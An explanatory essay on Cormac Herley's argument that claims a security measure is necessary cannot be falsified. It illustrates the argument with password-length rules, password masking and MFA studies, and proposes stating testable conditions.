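# The unfalsifiability of claims that a security measure is necessary

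## What it means to say that a security measure is necessary

People in charge of computers, buildings or borders often defend a precaution by calling it necessary, meaning that what they protect is not secure without it. The unfalsifiability of security claims is the thesis that no observation could show such a claim to be wrong. Cormac Herley formalized the thesis in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2016). He wrote about computer security, and most of his examples are passwords, but very little of the argument is specific to computers. It applies wherever someone defends a precaution by pointing to a harm that has not happened yet.

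Suppose a bank requires every customer to choose a password of at least 15 characters. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the login standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets this minimum for passwords used without a second check. Customers hate the rule. They mistype and forget their passwords, and the bank pays a help desk to reset them. At the end of the year, the fraud team reports that no thief got into an account by guessing its password, and a manager asks whether the bank needs the rule at all.

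The head of security answers that the rule worked. The manager suspects that nobody tried to break in. Thieves may also have tried and been stopped by the lock that closes an account after five wrong guesses, in which case eight characters might have worked just as well. All three explanations are consistent with zero break-ins. A log of failed guesses would help the bank decide which one fits the past year, but it would not settle the manager's question, because she wants to know what will happen to customers with shorter passwords from now on.

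Suppose also that the bank never applied the rule to a few thousand old accounts, and that thieves left those alone too. If the manager cites these accounts as evidence, the head of security can reply that those customers have been lucky so far, and the bank has no records that contradict this. Herley reported that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't establish that the password was secure, and another year without incident probably wouldn't either.

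### Necessary and sufficient

A *measure* is anything people do to prevent or limit an attack, such as the bank's 15-character rule. A *bad outcome* is the harm that the measure exists to prevent, here a thief getting into an account by guessing its password. Herley assumed only that people can recognise a bad outcome when it happens. The bank can do this without knowing anyone's password, because it sees the missing money. *Secure* means that the bad outcome will not happen at any time in the future. Herley considered leaving the future out of the definition but thought that this would defeat the purpose, which seems right because customers need their accounts to stay safe.

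A measure is *sufficient* if everything that has it is secure, and *necessary* if everything that lacks it is insecure. People easily confuse the two, so sorting the bank's accounts by password length and by what will eventually happen to each account helps.

| | No thief will ever guess it | A thief will guess it some day |
|---|---|---|
| **15 characters or more** | Fits both claims | Impossible if length is sufficient |
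| **Fewer than 15** | Impossible if length is necessary | Fits both claims |

A customer who picks "passwordpassword" has a 16-character password that a thief may well guess. One such break-in belongs in the upper right-hand box and refutes the claim that length is sufficient. It doesn't affect whether length is necessary, which depends only on the lower left-hand box.

To call long passwords necessary for security is to claim that the lower left-hand box is empty, meaning that no account with a short password is secure. This is equivalent to claiming that a short password is sufficient for insecurity, so that someone will eventually guess the password of every account that has a short one. If X is the set of passwords that meet the rule and Y is the set of secure ones, the claim is that Y lies inside X, which is the same as everything outside X lying outside Y. The wording about insecurity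 sounds much bolder. Many people would agree that long passwords are necessary, but probably fewer would predict that thieves will guess every short password at the bank, even though the first claim already implies it.

Herley thinks people miss this partly because they make a logical error. A defence against guessing keeps guessers out, but that doesn't mean a guesser will get into every account without it, just as not every house with an unlocked door is burgled.

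### Claims that no event could contradict

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. For example, "No thief will ever guess a password of 15 characters or more" would be falsified if a thief guessed "passwordpassword". The philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of statement. In one of his examples, "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because it is true whatever the weather. The second statement is therefore useless to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Popper thought that a theory gains content by excluding things that could happen, and he called irrefutability a vice, in a line that Herley put at the head of his paper. Philosophers have disputed whether falsifiability marks the border of science, but Herley took no side. He was concerned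 with the practical problem that people who rely on an unfalsifiable claim have no way to find out if they are mistaken.

An unfalsifiable claim that a security measure is necessary may still be true. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley described falsifiability as a way of staying "open to feedback". He pointed out that physicists believe Newton's laws but can also name the experiment that would change their minds. He thought password experts could be forgiven for getting a lot wrong, but not for taking decades to notice.

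The problem with the bank's rule is the phrase "some day". The prediction is that "a thief will guess this password some day", and its denial is that "no thief will ever guess this password". If B(t) means that a break-in happens at time t, and t ranges over future times, the prediction is ∃t B(t) and the denial is ∀t ¬B(t). A single break-in would confirm the prediction and refute the denial. Even a century without a break-in would do neither, because a thief could still guess the password later.

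Popper found the same asymmetry in statements about what exists. Finding one white raven confirms that white ravens exist, but no number of black ravens refutes it, because nobody can search the whole world. He counted this against the rival view that science consists of statements people can verify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist", which would have to count as scientific on that view.

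A prediction of this sort can be refuted once it has limits. For example, the prediction "A thief will guess this six-character password before the end of 2027" can fail, and the bank will know on 1 January 2028 whether it did. Popper made a related point about hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The bare claim that such an element existed did not help chemists find it. They found it only after Niels Bohr had predicted several of its properties, so they knew what to look for.

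The head of security has set no such limits. His claim that the rule is necessary amounts to predicting that every short password the bank's accounts might ever have will be guessed some day. To refute it, the manager would have to produce one that no thief will ever guess, but she can only produce passwords that nobody has guessed yet. Herley made this argument into a short formal proof.

### The quarrel over masked passwords

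Herley, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, started from two puzzles in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a set of slides on the same argument. The first was that experts insist on things nobody can do. A person with 100 accounts who follows the usual advice to use a strong random password for each, with no reuse, has to memorise the equivalent of about 1,360 digits of pi. The second was a quarrel over whether websites should mask a password (hide it behind dots as the user types). Herley asked why such a simple question is so hard.

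In 2009, Jakob Nielsen, a web usability specialist, proposed that websites stop masking passwords. He argued that the dots cause typing errors and that usually nobody is looking over the user's shoulder anyway. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, agreed with him on 26 June in *The Problem with Password Masking* (2009). On 3 July, after almost 165 comments and with the consensus against both men, Schneier took much of it back in *The Pros and Cons of Password Masking*: "So was I wrong? Maybe. Okay, probably."

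He still thought that people overstated the risk, since many users log in alone and a bystander will struggle to memorise a random string that appears on a screen for about a second. But he granted his readers' point that masking is one reason "shoulder surfing", the theft of passwords by onlookers, isn't more of a threat. The dispute then runs into the same problem as the bank. If few people lose passwords to onlookers, Nielsen's side can take it as a sign that onlookers are harmless, and the defenders of masking can take it as a sign that the dots work. A commenter on Schneier's blog gave a similar example, noting that if everyone always patched their computers, there would be no data to suggest that unpatched ones are a bad idea.

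Fifteen years on, the argument was still going. Hu, Alroomi and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking the Security and Usability of Password Masking*, sampled 100 popular websites, managed to test the login page on 66 of them, and saw masking on all 66. They knew of no public data that justified the practice. So they measured what they could, which was mostly the cost. In an experiment with 600 people, 97% of those who typed a visible password on a PC got in at the first attempt, against 90–92% of those who typed a masked one. On phones it was 93% against 85–88%. (Each group had about 60 people, and the differences could be chance.)

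Hu and colleagues' only evidence for the benefit of masking passwords was a survey of 202 people, 61% of whom said that others could see them type a password only occasionally, and 24% never. They did not count thefts, which they said would be hard because shoulder surfers are opportunists, often at work or at home, and people behave differently when a researcher is watching. They recommended masking by default with a button to turn it off, partly because 97% of the people they surveyed preferred some form of masking. NIST also advises sites to let users see what they type. Masking with an off button is probably a sensible compromise, but a preference for masking does not show that it prevents theft.

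Linux users have since revived the dispute. The command sudo, which lets a user act as the system's administrator, asks for a password and for 46 years showed nothing as the user typed it. In mid-February 2026, according to heise online's *sudo-rs shows password asterisks by default* (2026), the developers of a newer version, sudo-rs, switched to showing an asterisk for each character, which lets an onlooker count the characters.

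*Sudo-rs enables pwfeedback by default for Resolute Raccoon*, from the developers of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, defends showing asterisks as users type their passwords. It first argues from convenience: a silent prompt is new to many beginners, many other password prompts show dots or asterisks, and feedback helps people avoid typing errors. On security, it argues that anyone close enough to count the asterisks can also watch the keyboard, and that learning the length of a password saves an attacker almost no guessing. There are about 4.4 × 10³¹ possible passwords of exactly 16 characters, and all the shorter ones together come to roughly 1% of that. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a long and well-mixed password, and the asterisks would also show an onlooker which colleague uses only six characters. The developers cited no case in which someone had stolen a password by counting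 asterisks, or in which the silent prompt had prevented a theft.

An asterisk is a minor security measure, but Herley pointed out that people make claims of the same form about far heavier ones, such as surveillance by the US National Security Agency and backdoors in encryption, which their defenders call necessary to prevent terrorism. He thought that anyone who accepts some of these claims and rejects others needs a basis for the choice. The question now matters for AI too, because developers and governments have to decide which safeguards a model needs, such as output filters or protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. If nobody does serious harm with the model for a year, the safeguards may have stopped an attacker, or nobody may have tried to attack.

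## Why no observation can refute a claim of necessity

Herley's proof takes less than a page and uses only elementary set theory. He wrote x for whatever protects an asset, such as the password on a bank account or the software settings on a computer. The set Y contains every x that will prevent bad outcomes, and its complement, Yᶜ, contains every x that will not. For bank passwords, Y contains those that no thief will ever guess, and Yᶜ contains those that a thief will someday guess.

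A break-in shows that a password belonged to Yᶜ, but a password that nobody has guessed yet could belong to Y or Yᶜ. Herley called a set *untestable* if nobody can ever observe that something belongs to it. Y is untestable but Yᶜ is not, and the rest of the argument follows from that difference.

### Three claims about an untestable set

Claim 1 generalizes the point about "some day." A single event can verify a prediction with no time limit, but nothing can falsify it, because the event may still happen.

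Claim 2 is the one that matters most to the manager who wants to drop the 15-character rule. According to Claim 2, no possible observation falsifies a claim that something is necessary for membership of an untestable set. The head of security claims that Y lies inside X, the set of passwords that meet the rule. Written with the equivalent claim about insecurity on the right, this is:

Y ⊆ X ⟺ Xᶜ ⊆ Yᶜ

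To refute him, the manager needs a member of Xᶜ ∩ Y, a password that breaks the rule but is still secure. She can find plenty of passwords in Xᶜ among the bank's old accounts. But Y is untestable, so she can never observe that one of them is in Y, and therefore can never observe a counterexample.

The same argument works for any X. If the bank made customers choose their passwords on a Tuesday, and the head of security called this necessary, the manager still couldn't refute the claim. She would need a password that a customer chose on another day and that no thief will ever guess. In his interview with the IEEE, Herley imagined someone telling him that the best experts had examined a computer and found it impenetrable. He could still call it insecure, and the owner couldn't prove him wrong. So the fact that nobody has refuted a claim of necessity is not evidence for it.

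The claim is that for every password outside X there is some time at which a thief guesses it (∀x ∈ Xᶜ ∃t B(x, t)). *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) traces the study of such "all-and-some" statements to early work by the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins. One example is "For every metal there is a melting point." A chemist who heats a metal to 3,000 degrees without melting it has not refuted this, since it may melt at 4,000. Nor can she verify it by melting a hundred metals, since there may be others. Watkins concluded that all-and-some statements are neither falsifiable nor verifiable, provided that the things they cover are unlimited in number. This goes a little further than Claim 2. A break-in proves that one short password was insecure, but no number of break-ins proves it of all the short passwords that customers might ever choose, so the head of security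 can't establish his claim by observation either.

He can collect examples, though. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical*, compared doctrines that people can confirm but never refute to the claim that a house is haunted. A visitor who hears rustling and sees a moving shape has confirmed it, if inconclusively. A visitor who sits through a silent night has refuted nothing, because ghosts are often invisible. Watkins noticed that believers sometimes treat a very few instances as a triumphant vindication. A bank that has lost money through one guessed password will probably hear about it at every meeting for years, while nobody brings up the thousands of short passwords that caused no trouble. (Watkins did not think such doctrines were nonsense. He regarded them as true or false, and worth rational argument, but not as empirical.)

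Claim 3 concerns measures that people already have good reason to think sufficient. A single theft from an account with the measure would refute sufficiency (X ⊆ Y). Suppose years pass without such a theft, so the measure earns some trust. If somebody then claims that the measure is also necessary, no observation can contradict this second claim, by Claim 2. Herley called this step "an extremely easy upgrade path". People may not notice that they have taken it, because break-ins at accounts without the measure fit both claims equally well.

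Herley's example is the set of random passwords longer than 40 characters, which he called Y₄₀. Even with only lowercase letters, there are about 10⁵⁸ passwords of 41 characters, so nobody expects a thief to guess a random one. Calling these passwords necessary implies that thieves will eventually guess every other password. Hardly anyone would believe that, but Herley couldn't refute it with his own six-letter password at the online retailer, which was one of only about 309 million possibilities and had gone unguessed for fifteen years. He would have to know that nobody will ever guess it.

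Long passwords might still serve as counterexamples to other claims. Suppose everyone agrees that Y₄₀ lies inside Y, and the head of security claims that a password needs a special character, such as %, to be secure. A random string of 41 lowercase letters is then secure without one, so his claim is false. The same string doesn't refute the 15-character rule, because it obeys that rule. Herley briefly mentioned this kind of counterexample and pointed out that it rests on an assumption about what attackers can't do, rather than on an observation.

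When Schneier wrote about the paper on his blog in May 2016, a reader who signed as C commented that people can argue against the need for a measure by setting up an alternative system that makes it redundant. Herley replied that people can prove that a system has some property, but can't falsify the claim that the property is necessary. Herley was right that no observation can falsify that claim, but C's argument probably deserves more attention than he gave it. Someone who accepts that a password of 41 random letters is safe can't consistently call special characters necessary. To do so, they would have to say that thieves might guess the 41 letters, which few experts would want to defend.

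### Definitions, design goals and possible attacks

If observation can't refute a claim of necessity, perhaps someone can prove it, and then nobody would need to refute it. Herley's answer was that a deduction never yields more than its premises contain. To conclude that Y lies inside X, a person needs a premise that already places Y inside some set, and such a premise is itself a claim of necessity. (He listed facts about sets that Y does not intersect among those that can't help, which seems to be a slip. If no secure password lies in Z, then Y lies inside Zᶜ. But "no secure password lies in Z" is a claim of necessity too, so somebody still has to assume it, and his conclusion stands.)

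The premise must be either an assumption about the world or a definition. If it is an assumption, Claim 2 applies to it. If it is a definition, the claim no longer answers the manager's question, which was about thefts. Suppose the bank defines a secure password as one with more than six characters. Longer passwords are then necessary for security by definition, but the definition doesn't address thefts. Herley considered what can be inferred about customers who comply with such a definition and those who don't. From the definition alone, nobody can infer that the customers who comply will do better on average, or that even one of them will. His slides give the strongest available statement as "Possible difference".

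The same problem arises with claims that seem too simple to dispute. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot considered the statement that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key. If "more secure" means "longer", the statement is true even when both keys are short enough to guess easily, when both are too long to guess at all, and when the attacker steals the key, so its length doesn't matter. The statement implies something about outcomes only if we add that someone is mounting an attack that 128 bits makes much harder than 64 does. They made the same point about a computer with a password and one without. By definition, the password blocks those attackers for whom a password is a barrier. They remarked that people could justify anything this way, even Faraday cages, which are metal enclosures that block radio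 signals.

Engineers propose a more practical definition of security as meeting a list of design goals. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be the sets of systems that meet each goal, and let Y_g be their intersection, the set of systems that meet every goal. An engineer can check whether a system belongs to Y_g, so people can falsify claims about what is necessary for membership. This leaves open how Y_g, which the engineers can check, relates to Y, which the customers care about.

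An attacker can refute the claim that the goals are sufficient, Y_g ⊆ Y, by finding a way in that the designers had not considered. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the well-known example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers wrote 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and proved, among other things, that programs could not read data they were not supposed to read. Four years after that proof, researchers showed that an attack called Spectre could infer secrets from tiny differences in how long the processor took to do its work. The developers' goals did not cover timing. According to Böhme, people have known since then that seL4 must also run in a time that does not depend on its secrets.

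Herley thought that adding a goal after an attack of this kind shows that people don't define security as meeting the goals. If they did, seL4 would still have counted as secure, and there would have been nothing to fix. The claim that the goals are necessary, Y ⊆ Y_g, remains irrefutable, because a counterexample would be a system that misses a goal and will never be harmed as a result. Böhme's "must" is sound as a statement about what it takes to guarantee confidentiality, but nobody can observe that a particular machine would never have leaked a secret without the extra goal. Böhme recommended that defenders search for an attack that works despite their methods, change the system and the methods to deal with it, and start again. This is a good way to find missing goals, but no step in it would reveal an unnecessary one.

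The third way out is to call something insecure if a bad outcome *can* happen, even if it never does. The computer scientist Fred Schneider wrote that a secure system must defend against "all possible attacks", including unknown ones. Herley read this as a definition, since nobody could falsify it as a claim. Let K be the set of things for which bad outcomes cannot happen. K lies inside Y, because an outcome that cannot happen will not happen. But K is only part of Y, so no fact about K can establish what all members of Y have in common. K is also untestable, since nobody can observe that an outcome is impossible, so Claim 2 applies to it directly.

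Many people in the field avoid this problem by treating K and Y as the same set. Herley quoted a textbook by Charles and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger in which attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". Without the words in brackets, this is a tautology. Those words add a prediction with no time limit, which is unfalsifiable by Claim 1. People defend this prediction by arguing that many attacks on computers, unlike burglaries, cost almost nothing, so somebody is bound to try them. That is a reason to expect many attacks, but not every possible one. For example, a thief could presumably have found some way to guess Herley's six letters, but none did in fifteen years.

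The head of security may claim only that a thief can get in without the rule. Herley considered this empty, because it amounts to saying that whatever the rule doesn't prevent remains possible. That seems slightly harsh. If the bank hires a tester who guesses a customer's short password in an afternoon, the tester has shown that this password can be guessed quickly, but not that every short password can be, or that a thief will ever try.

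### Assumptions about the attacker

Whether six lowercase letters are enough depends on what the thief can do. If he has to guess on the retailer's website, and the site allows five wrong guesses a day, he needs about 169,000 years to try all 309 million possibilities. Websites usually store each password as a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the original. If the thief steals the file of hashes, he can test guesses on his own computer. At a billion guesses a second, he would try them all in a third of a second.

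The conclusion that longer passwords are necessary depends on assuming that thieves can get the file, while the conclusion that some length is sufficient depends on assuming that they cannot make more than a certain number of guesses (Herley and van Oorschot used 10¹⁴ as an example). Experience can refute only the second assumption. If thieves can make more guesses than the bank assumed, the bank will find out as soon as one of them succeeds. But if thieves could never have got the file, nothing will reveal the mistake, because a year without a theft does not show that theft was impossible. Since nobody can verify that attackers are unable to do something, nobody can refute the assumption that they can.

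There may still be strong evidence that attackers can do something. Thieves have stolen password files from many companies, so it is sensible for a bank to plan for such a theft. Herley's point is that defenders who underestimate attackers eventually find out painfully, but those who overestimate them get no sign of their mistake.

For the same reason, his argument does not apply to cryptographers' proofs. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. Cryptographers can prove it secure if they assume that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. This assumption is about what attackers cannot do, so a successful attack could refute it. Nobody claims that the method is the only way to share a key, or that any part of it is necessary. A proof of sufficiency is enough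 for people who need a key, because they want a method that works.

Such proofs are conditional, and in some documented cases the conditions failed. In the late 1990s, when NIST was choosing a new standard cipher, the designers of a candidate called DFC claimed what they called provable security, having proved under a certain mathematical model that one component protected the cipher against some forms of attack. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, other cryptographers then attacked reduced versions of DFC by methods outside the model. The designers maintained that their proofs added value, but conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability."

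Verification did better in a test of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. *The HACMS program*, an account of a US military research programme on verified software, describes how John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, reported in 2011 that he had found 325 bugs by feeding random programs to various compilers. Some were in CompCert, whose developers had proved it correct. But those bugs were in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed were correct. Regehr found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert after about six years of processor time, though he found some in that part of every other compiler he tested.

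This is roughly what we would expect from Herley and van Oorschot's argument that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable, because whether it meets a proof's assumptions is an empirical question. A proof concentrates doubt on those assumptions, so people know where to look. In CompCert's case, people checked them and fixed the problems they found. But nobody could run a similar test to find out whether CompCert needed to be verified.

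### Deadlines, closed accounts and degrees of risk

The weakest part of the proof is probably the premise that Y is untestable. It depends on the prediction having no time limit, and Claim 1 makes an exception for predictions that have one. If the head of security says that thieves will guess every short password within fifteen years, Herley's six-letter password refutes him. In symbols, the claim is now ∀x ∈ Xᶜ ∃t ≤ T B(x, t), and one short password that nobody has guessed by time T is a counterexample. The head of security can always name a later date, but the manager can then check the claim on that date.

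Deadlines of this kind are less artificial than they may look, because few things need protection for ever. Suppose a customer opens a bank account with a six-letter password, keeps it for ten years, loses nothing and closes it. The bank deletes the account, so no thief can now break into it by guessing the password. The password has kept bad outcomes away for as long as there was anything to protect, which is all that membership of Y requires. The bank has therefore observed a member of Xᶜ ∩ Y, and the claim that long passwords are necessary is false.

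This objection seems right as far as it goes. People can observe that something with a finite life belongs to Y, but only when it is too late to help the owner. Herley's result still holds for the accounts that are open today, which are the ones the manager has to decide about. To apply what she learned from the closed account to them, she has to assume that thieves will keep behaving much as they did.

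The head of security might reply that a thief could have got into the closed account without anyone noticing. Herley ruled this out by assuming that people recognise a bad outcome, and he admitted that without this assumption every statement about outcomes would be unfalsifiable. The assumption is reasonable for a bank, since customers notice missing money, but not for harms that are harder to detect. In 2018 Google released a version of Android with a tool for cropping images. Böhme recounted that researchers discovered only in 2023 that the tool left the cropped part in the file. Someone who cropped a card number out of a picture before sharing it had still shared the number, and would probably never have known if a stranger recovered it. When harm can go unnoticed like this, the closed account is no longer a clear counterexample. People also can't correct a mistaken belief that a measure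 is sufficient if they don't notice it failing, which is how users of the cropping tool came to trust it for five years.

Even if every theft is discovered, deadlines and closed accounts refute only the strict claim that thieves will guess every short password. The head of security can easily give up that claim. He will say he meant only that short passwords are riskier, and that the customer who closed her account was lucky. Because a claim about risk allows for lucky customers, no single account can contradict it. A large number of uneventful accounts would make the claim somewhat less probable, but would not refute it.

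Some readers of Schneier's blog thought that Herley was attacking the wrong claim. One of them, JimFIve, objected that security is a spectrum. He said some things are certainly insecure, but whether those in the middle are secure depends on whether the threat is a neighbour or the NSA. Schneier himself called Herley's conclusion "both true and not true". He agreed that nobody can demonstrate that an airport measure is unnecessary, but thought that people can still estimate what different measures achieve for their cost and compare them, even if this is "more of an art than a science". Herley answered that he was all for such comparisons, but worried that someone can always respond to a lack of visible benefit with "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", and that it is hard to make progress if this is allowed to settle the matter.

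The readers were right about how most experts think, but they had not found a mistake in the proof. A thief either guesses a password some day or he doesn't, so Y either holds or doesn't, even though risk comes in degrees. The claim that a measure lowers the risk is an improvement claim, which is weaker than a claim of necessity and has its own problems when people try to test it. The head of security could keep the word "necessary" if he attached a number to it, for example by saying that without the 15-character rule thieves will break into at least one account in a thousand every year. The manager could check that against the old accounts.

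## Claims that a measure improves security, and how to test them

People who give security advice probably mean most of it as *improvement claims*, like the head of security's fallback position that short passwords are riskier. Herley's example was the advice to change passwords regularly, which NIST has since dropped. He wrote the claim as:

Security(X) > Security(not X)

Nobody can measure security directly, so a test has to compare observable outcomes, such as thefts, hijacked accounts or fraud losses, between those who use the measure and those who don't. If the users fare better, Herley considered the claim established. If they fare worse, the measure does harm. The third possibility is that they fare about equally well, meaning any difference could easily be chance. Herley asked whether this refutes the claim, and found that defenders of a measure nearly always have a reason to say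 it doesn't. If they are right every time, claims of improvement are as unfalsifiable as claims of necessity.

The favourable result is slightly weaker evidence than he suggested. Customers who choose long passwords may also be more careful about what they click on, in which case they would lose less money even if password length had no effect. Or thieves may rob less protected customers instead, so that the bank loses as much as before. Both problems appear in the studies below.

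Defining security as something easier to measure, such as the number of guesses a password withstands, still leaves a gap between the definition and actual thefts. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, criticised a study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic computer defences, for a similar gap. The study's researchers invented four firms, drew 200 software flaws at random from a list of ten thousand, and found that the scheme at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 flaws that might affect the firms. But attackers don't choose flaws at random, and only ever use about 5% of them. The researchers also assumed that firms install updates promptly, which many don't.

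### Reasons to discount a finding of no difference

A second line of defence makes no visible difference until the first one fails. Herley's example is a ship's lifeboats, which don't affect the voyage unless the ship sinks. The bank's rule is partly a measure of this kind. While thieves have to guess on the website, the main protection is the lock that closes an account after five wrong guesses, and long passwords matter mainly if someone steals the file of hashes. Equal losses in an ordinary year therefore don't show whether length is useful. The same argument could be used to defend a useless measure, since a lifeboat with a hole in it also makes no difference to a safe crossing.

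Another reason is that attackers adapt. They may leave a weakness alone because they haven't found it or because they have an easier way in. Herley suggested that looking over people's shoulders takes a thief far more effort than guessing passwords or recording keystrokes with malicious software. If websites that show passwords have no more thefts than websites that mask them, this may only mean that thieves are using easier methods. Someone who favors masking could therefore argue that onlookers might become a problem once those methods are blocked. This is possible, but attackers will usually have some easier method, so the same argument could be made indefinitely.

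The attack may also be too rare for a study to detect a difference. Suppose that it hits one user in a million each year and that a measure halves the risk. A standard formula gives the number of users needed in each group, if the researchers watch them all for a year:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly risk without the measure and p₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly finding an effect to 5% if the measure does nothing, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula leaves out a correction that hardly matters when attacks are rare. With p₁ = 10⁻⁶ and p₂ = 0.5 × 10⁻⁶, the fraction is 6 million. Multiplying it by (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84, gives about 47 million users in each group for one year. This fits Herley's estimate of millions of users for several years, since a study with ten million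 users in each group would take nearly five years. A bank with 200,000 customers, half of them in each group, would need 470 years.

The number of victims matters more than the number of users. In this example, the researchers would expect 47 victims in the unprotected group and about 24 in the protected one. They would need the same number of victims to test any measure that halves the rate of a rare attack. If the attack hits one user in a thousand each year, they would expect 47 victims in a year among 47,000 unprotected users. Testing a more effective measure requires fewer victims, and testing a weak one requires far more.

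| Cut in risk | Victims needed in the unprotected group | Users per group for a year, at 1 attack per million | Users per group for a year, at 1 attack per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 | 8 million | 8,000 |
| 50% | 47 | 47 million | 47,000 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 million |

(The top row is only a rough guide, because the formula becomes unreliable with so few victims.)

Rarity is therefore a good reason to ignore a small study that found nothing, but not a large enough one. The manager can ask the head of security how large an effect he expects, work out how many victims a study would need to detect it, and hold him to the result once a study has that many. The lifeboat excuse and the appeal to adaptive attackers have no such limit unless someone sets one.

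### Naming the condition in advance

Herley's remedy was to supply one. Whoever recommends a measure should name a *stated condition*, meaning the circumstances, fixed in advance, in which the measure must make a visible difference if it works. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks. If passengers on sinking ships survive equally often with and without lifeboats, then lifeboats don't save lives, and their defenders have no excuse left. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given", the defender agrees beforehand that

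Outcome(X | condition) ≈ Outcome(not X | condition)

would show that

Security(X | condition) = Security(not X | condition).

Herley complained in his slides that people fail to do this even for measures as familiar as strong passwords and password masking.

The condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" makes a claim impossible to refute when nobody defines sufficient motivation. Suppose thieves attack the bank, and customers with short passwords lose no more than customers with long ones. The head of security can say that more motivated thieves would have guessed the short passwords. His only test of sufficient motivation is whether the thieves succeed, so no attack can prove him wrong. Herley and van Oorschot compared such vague claims to "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge". Scotsmen who go without sugar confirm the claim, but those who take it can't refute it, because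 nobody has said what makes a Scotsman "true". They thought that having to name the evidence against a claim forces people to make the claim clear.

Some organisations avoid the problem by claiming nothing. Herley found that a US government computer-security team offered its password advice as "tips", and that OWASP, a group that publishes guidance on web security, called its advice "best practices". Readers cannot tell from either label what will happen if they ignore the advice.

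Suppose a head of security says, "Customers should use long passwords to protect themselves against a sufficiently motivated attacker." He could instead say, "If thieves copy our file of hashed passwords, then over the following year they will take over at most half as many accounts per thousand among customers whose passwords have 15 or more characters as among those whose passwords have 8 to 14." The second claim specifies what the thieves have, what counts as harm, how long to wait and how large the difference must be. If thieves copy the file and take over 60 per thousand accounts with short passwords and 58 per thousand with long ones, the second claim is false, however motivated the thieves were.

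A claim that a measure improves security needs to say by how much, for example that a rule halves losses, so that a study can refute it. No study can show that a measure has exactly zero effect, only that any effect is smaller than some amount. Someone who claims only "some improvement" can therefore always say that the improvement was too small to detect.

Herley called his remedy "a partial answer", and it leaves a large gap. Stating a condition lets people find out what a measure does when the condition holds, but not how often it will hold. Lifeboats save people when ships sink, for example, but are pointless on a garden pond. The bank's decision depends on the chance that someone steals the file, multiplied by the number of takeovers the rule would then prevent. If the head of security says only that someone will steal the file some day, he is again making a prediction that nobody can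 refute. But the manager now knows what they disagree about, and she can look up how often banks lose such files.

### Accounts with a second login check

The best numbers are for multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires something besides a password to log in, such as a code from a phone. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, estimated how often attackers broke into business accounts with and without MFA. Many people who notice a break-in change their password and tell nobody, so counting reports would have missed those cases. The researchers instead used a method that epidemiologists use to estimate the number of drug users. A specialist team examined the logs of a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and confirmed 1,525 break-ins at accounts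 with MFA and 15,195 at accounts without it. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of the break-ins the team had caught, and scaled up the counts.

They arrived at about 59,000 break-ins with MFA and 7.1 million without, or 0.0079% and 1.0071% of accounts. This is a reduction in risk of 99.2%. With rates like these, the sample-size formula asks for only about 800 accounts in each group, and Microsoft had hundreds of millions, so rarity was no obstacle. (They also reported that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA remained secure. This sounds even better, but so did almost 99% of the accounts without it.)

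The exact figure of 99.2% probably isn't very reliable. Meyer and colleagues multiplied the confirmed break-ins by about 39 for accounts with MFA and by about 466 for accounts without it. If the specialists had caught the same share of break-ins in both groups, the reduction would have been about 91%. The organisations also chose whether to use MFA, and those that did were probably more careful in other ways. In addition, Microsoft sells the product. Still, carefulness alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, let alone a hundredfold one.

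A smaller part of the study comes close to what Herley asked for. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and found 7,861 that had MFA and had been targeted by attackers using the right password. The condition, that a thief has the password and uses it, is one anyone can check. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attempts. It failed in 1.66% of cases when the code came by text message and in about 1% when the user had Microsoft's own app. There was no comparison group, but a thief with the right password would presumably have got into most accounts that required nothing else.

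Google had published a similar study of personal accounts in 2019. According to Meyer and colleagues, it found that extra login checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of mass phishing attacks (fraudulent messages meant to trick people into revealing their passwords) and 76% of attacks on a particular person. For people worried about motivated attackers, the 76% figure is more useful than the phrase "sufficiently motivated".

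However, when the insurance broker Marsh compared whole firms instead of accounts, MFA was the weakest of the eleven measures it tested. According to Woods and Seymour, who reviewed 18 studies of this kind, firms with MFA were 1.44 times less likely to make an insurance claim after an attack, while firms that "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off services they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely. Woods and Seymour suggested that firms apply MFA inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients are large firms with more capable attackers. The account-level and firm-level results could both be right, because a firm with MFA on most of its accounts can still lose money through one account that lacks it, or through an unpatched server that has nothing to do with logins.

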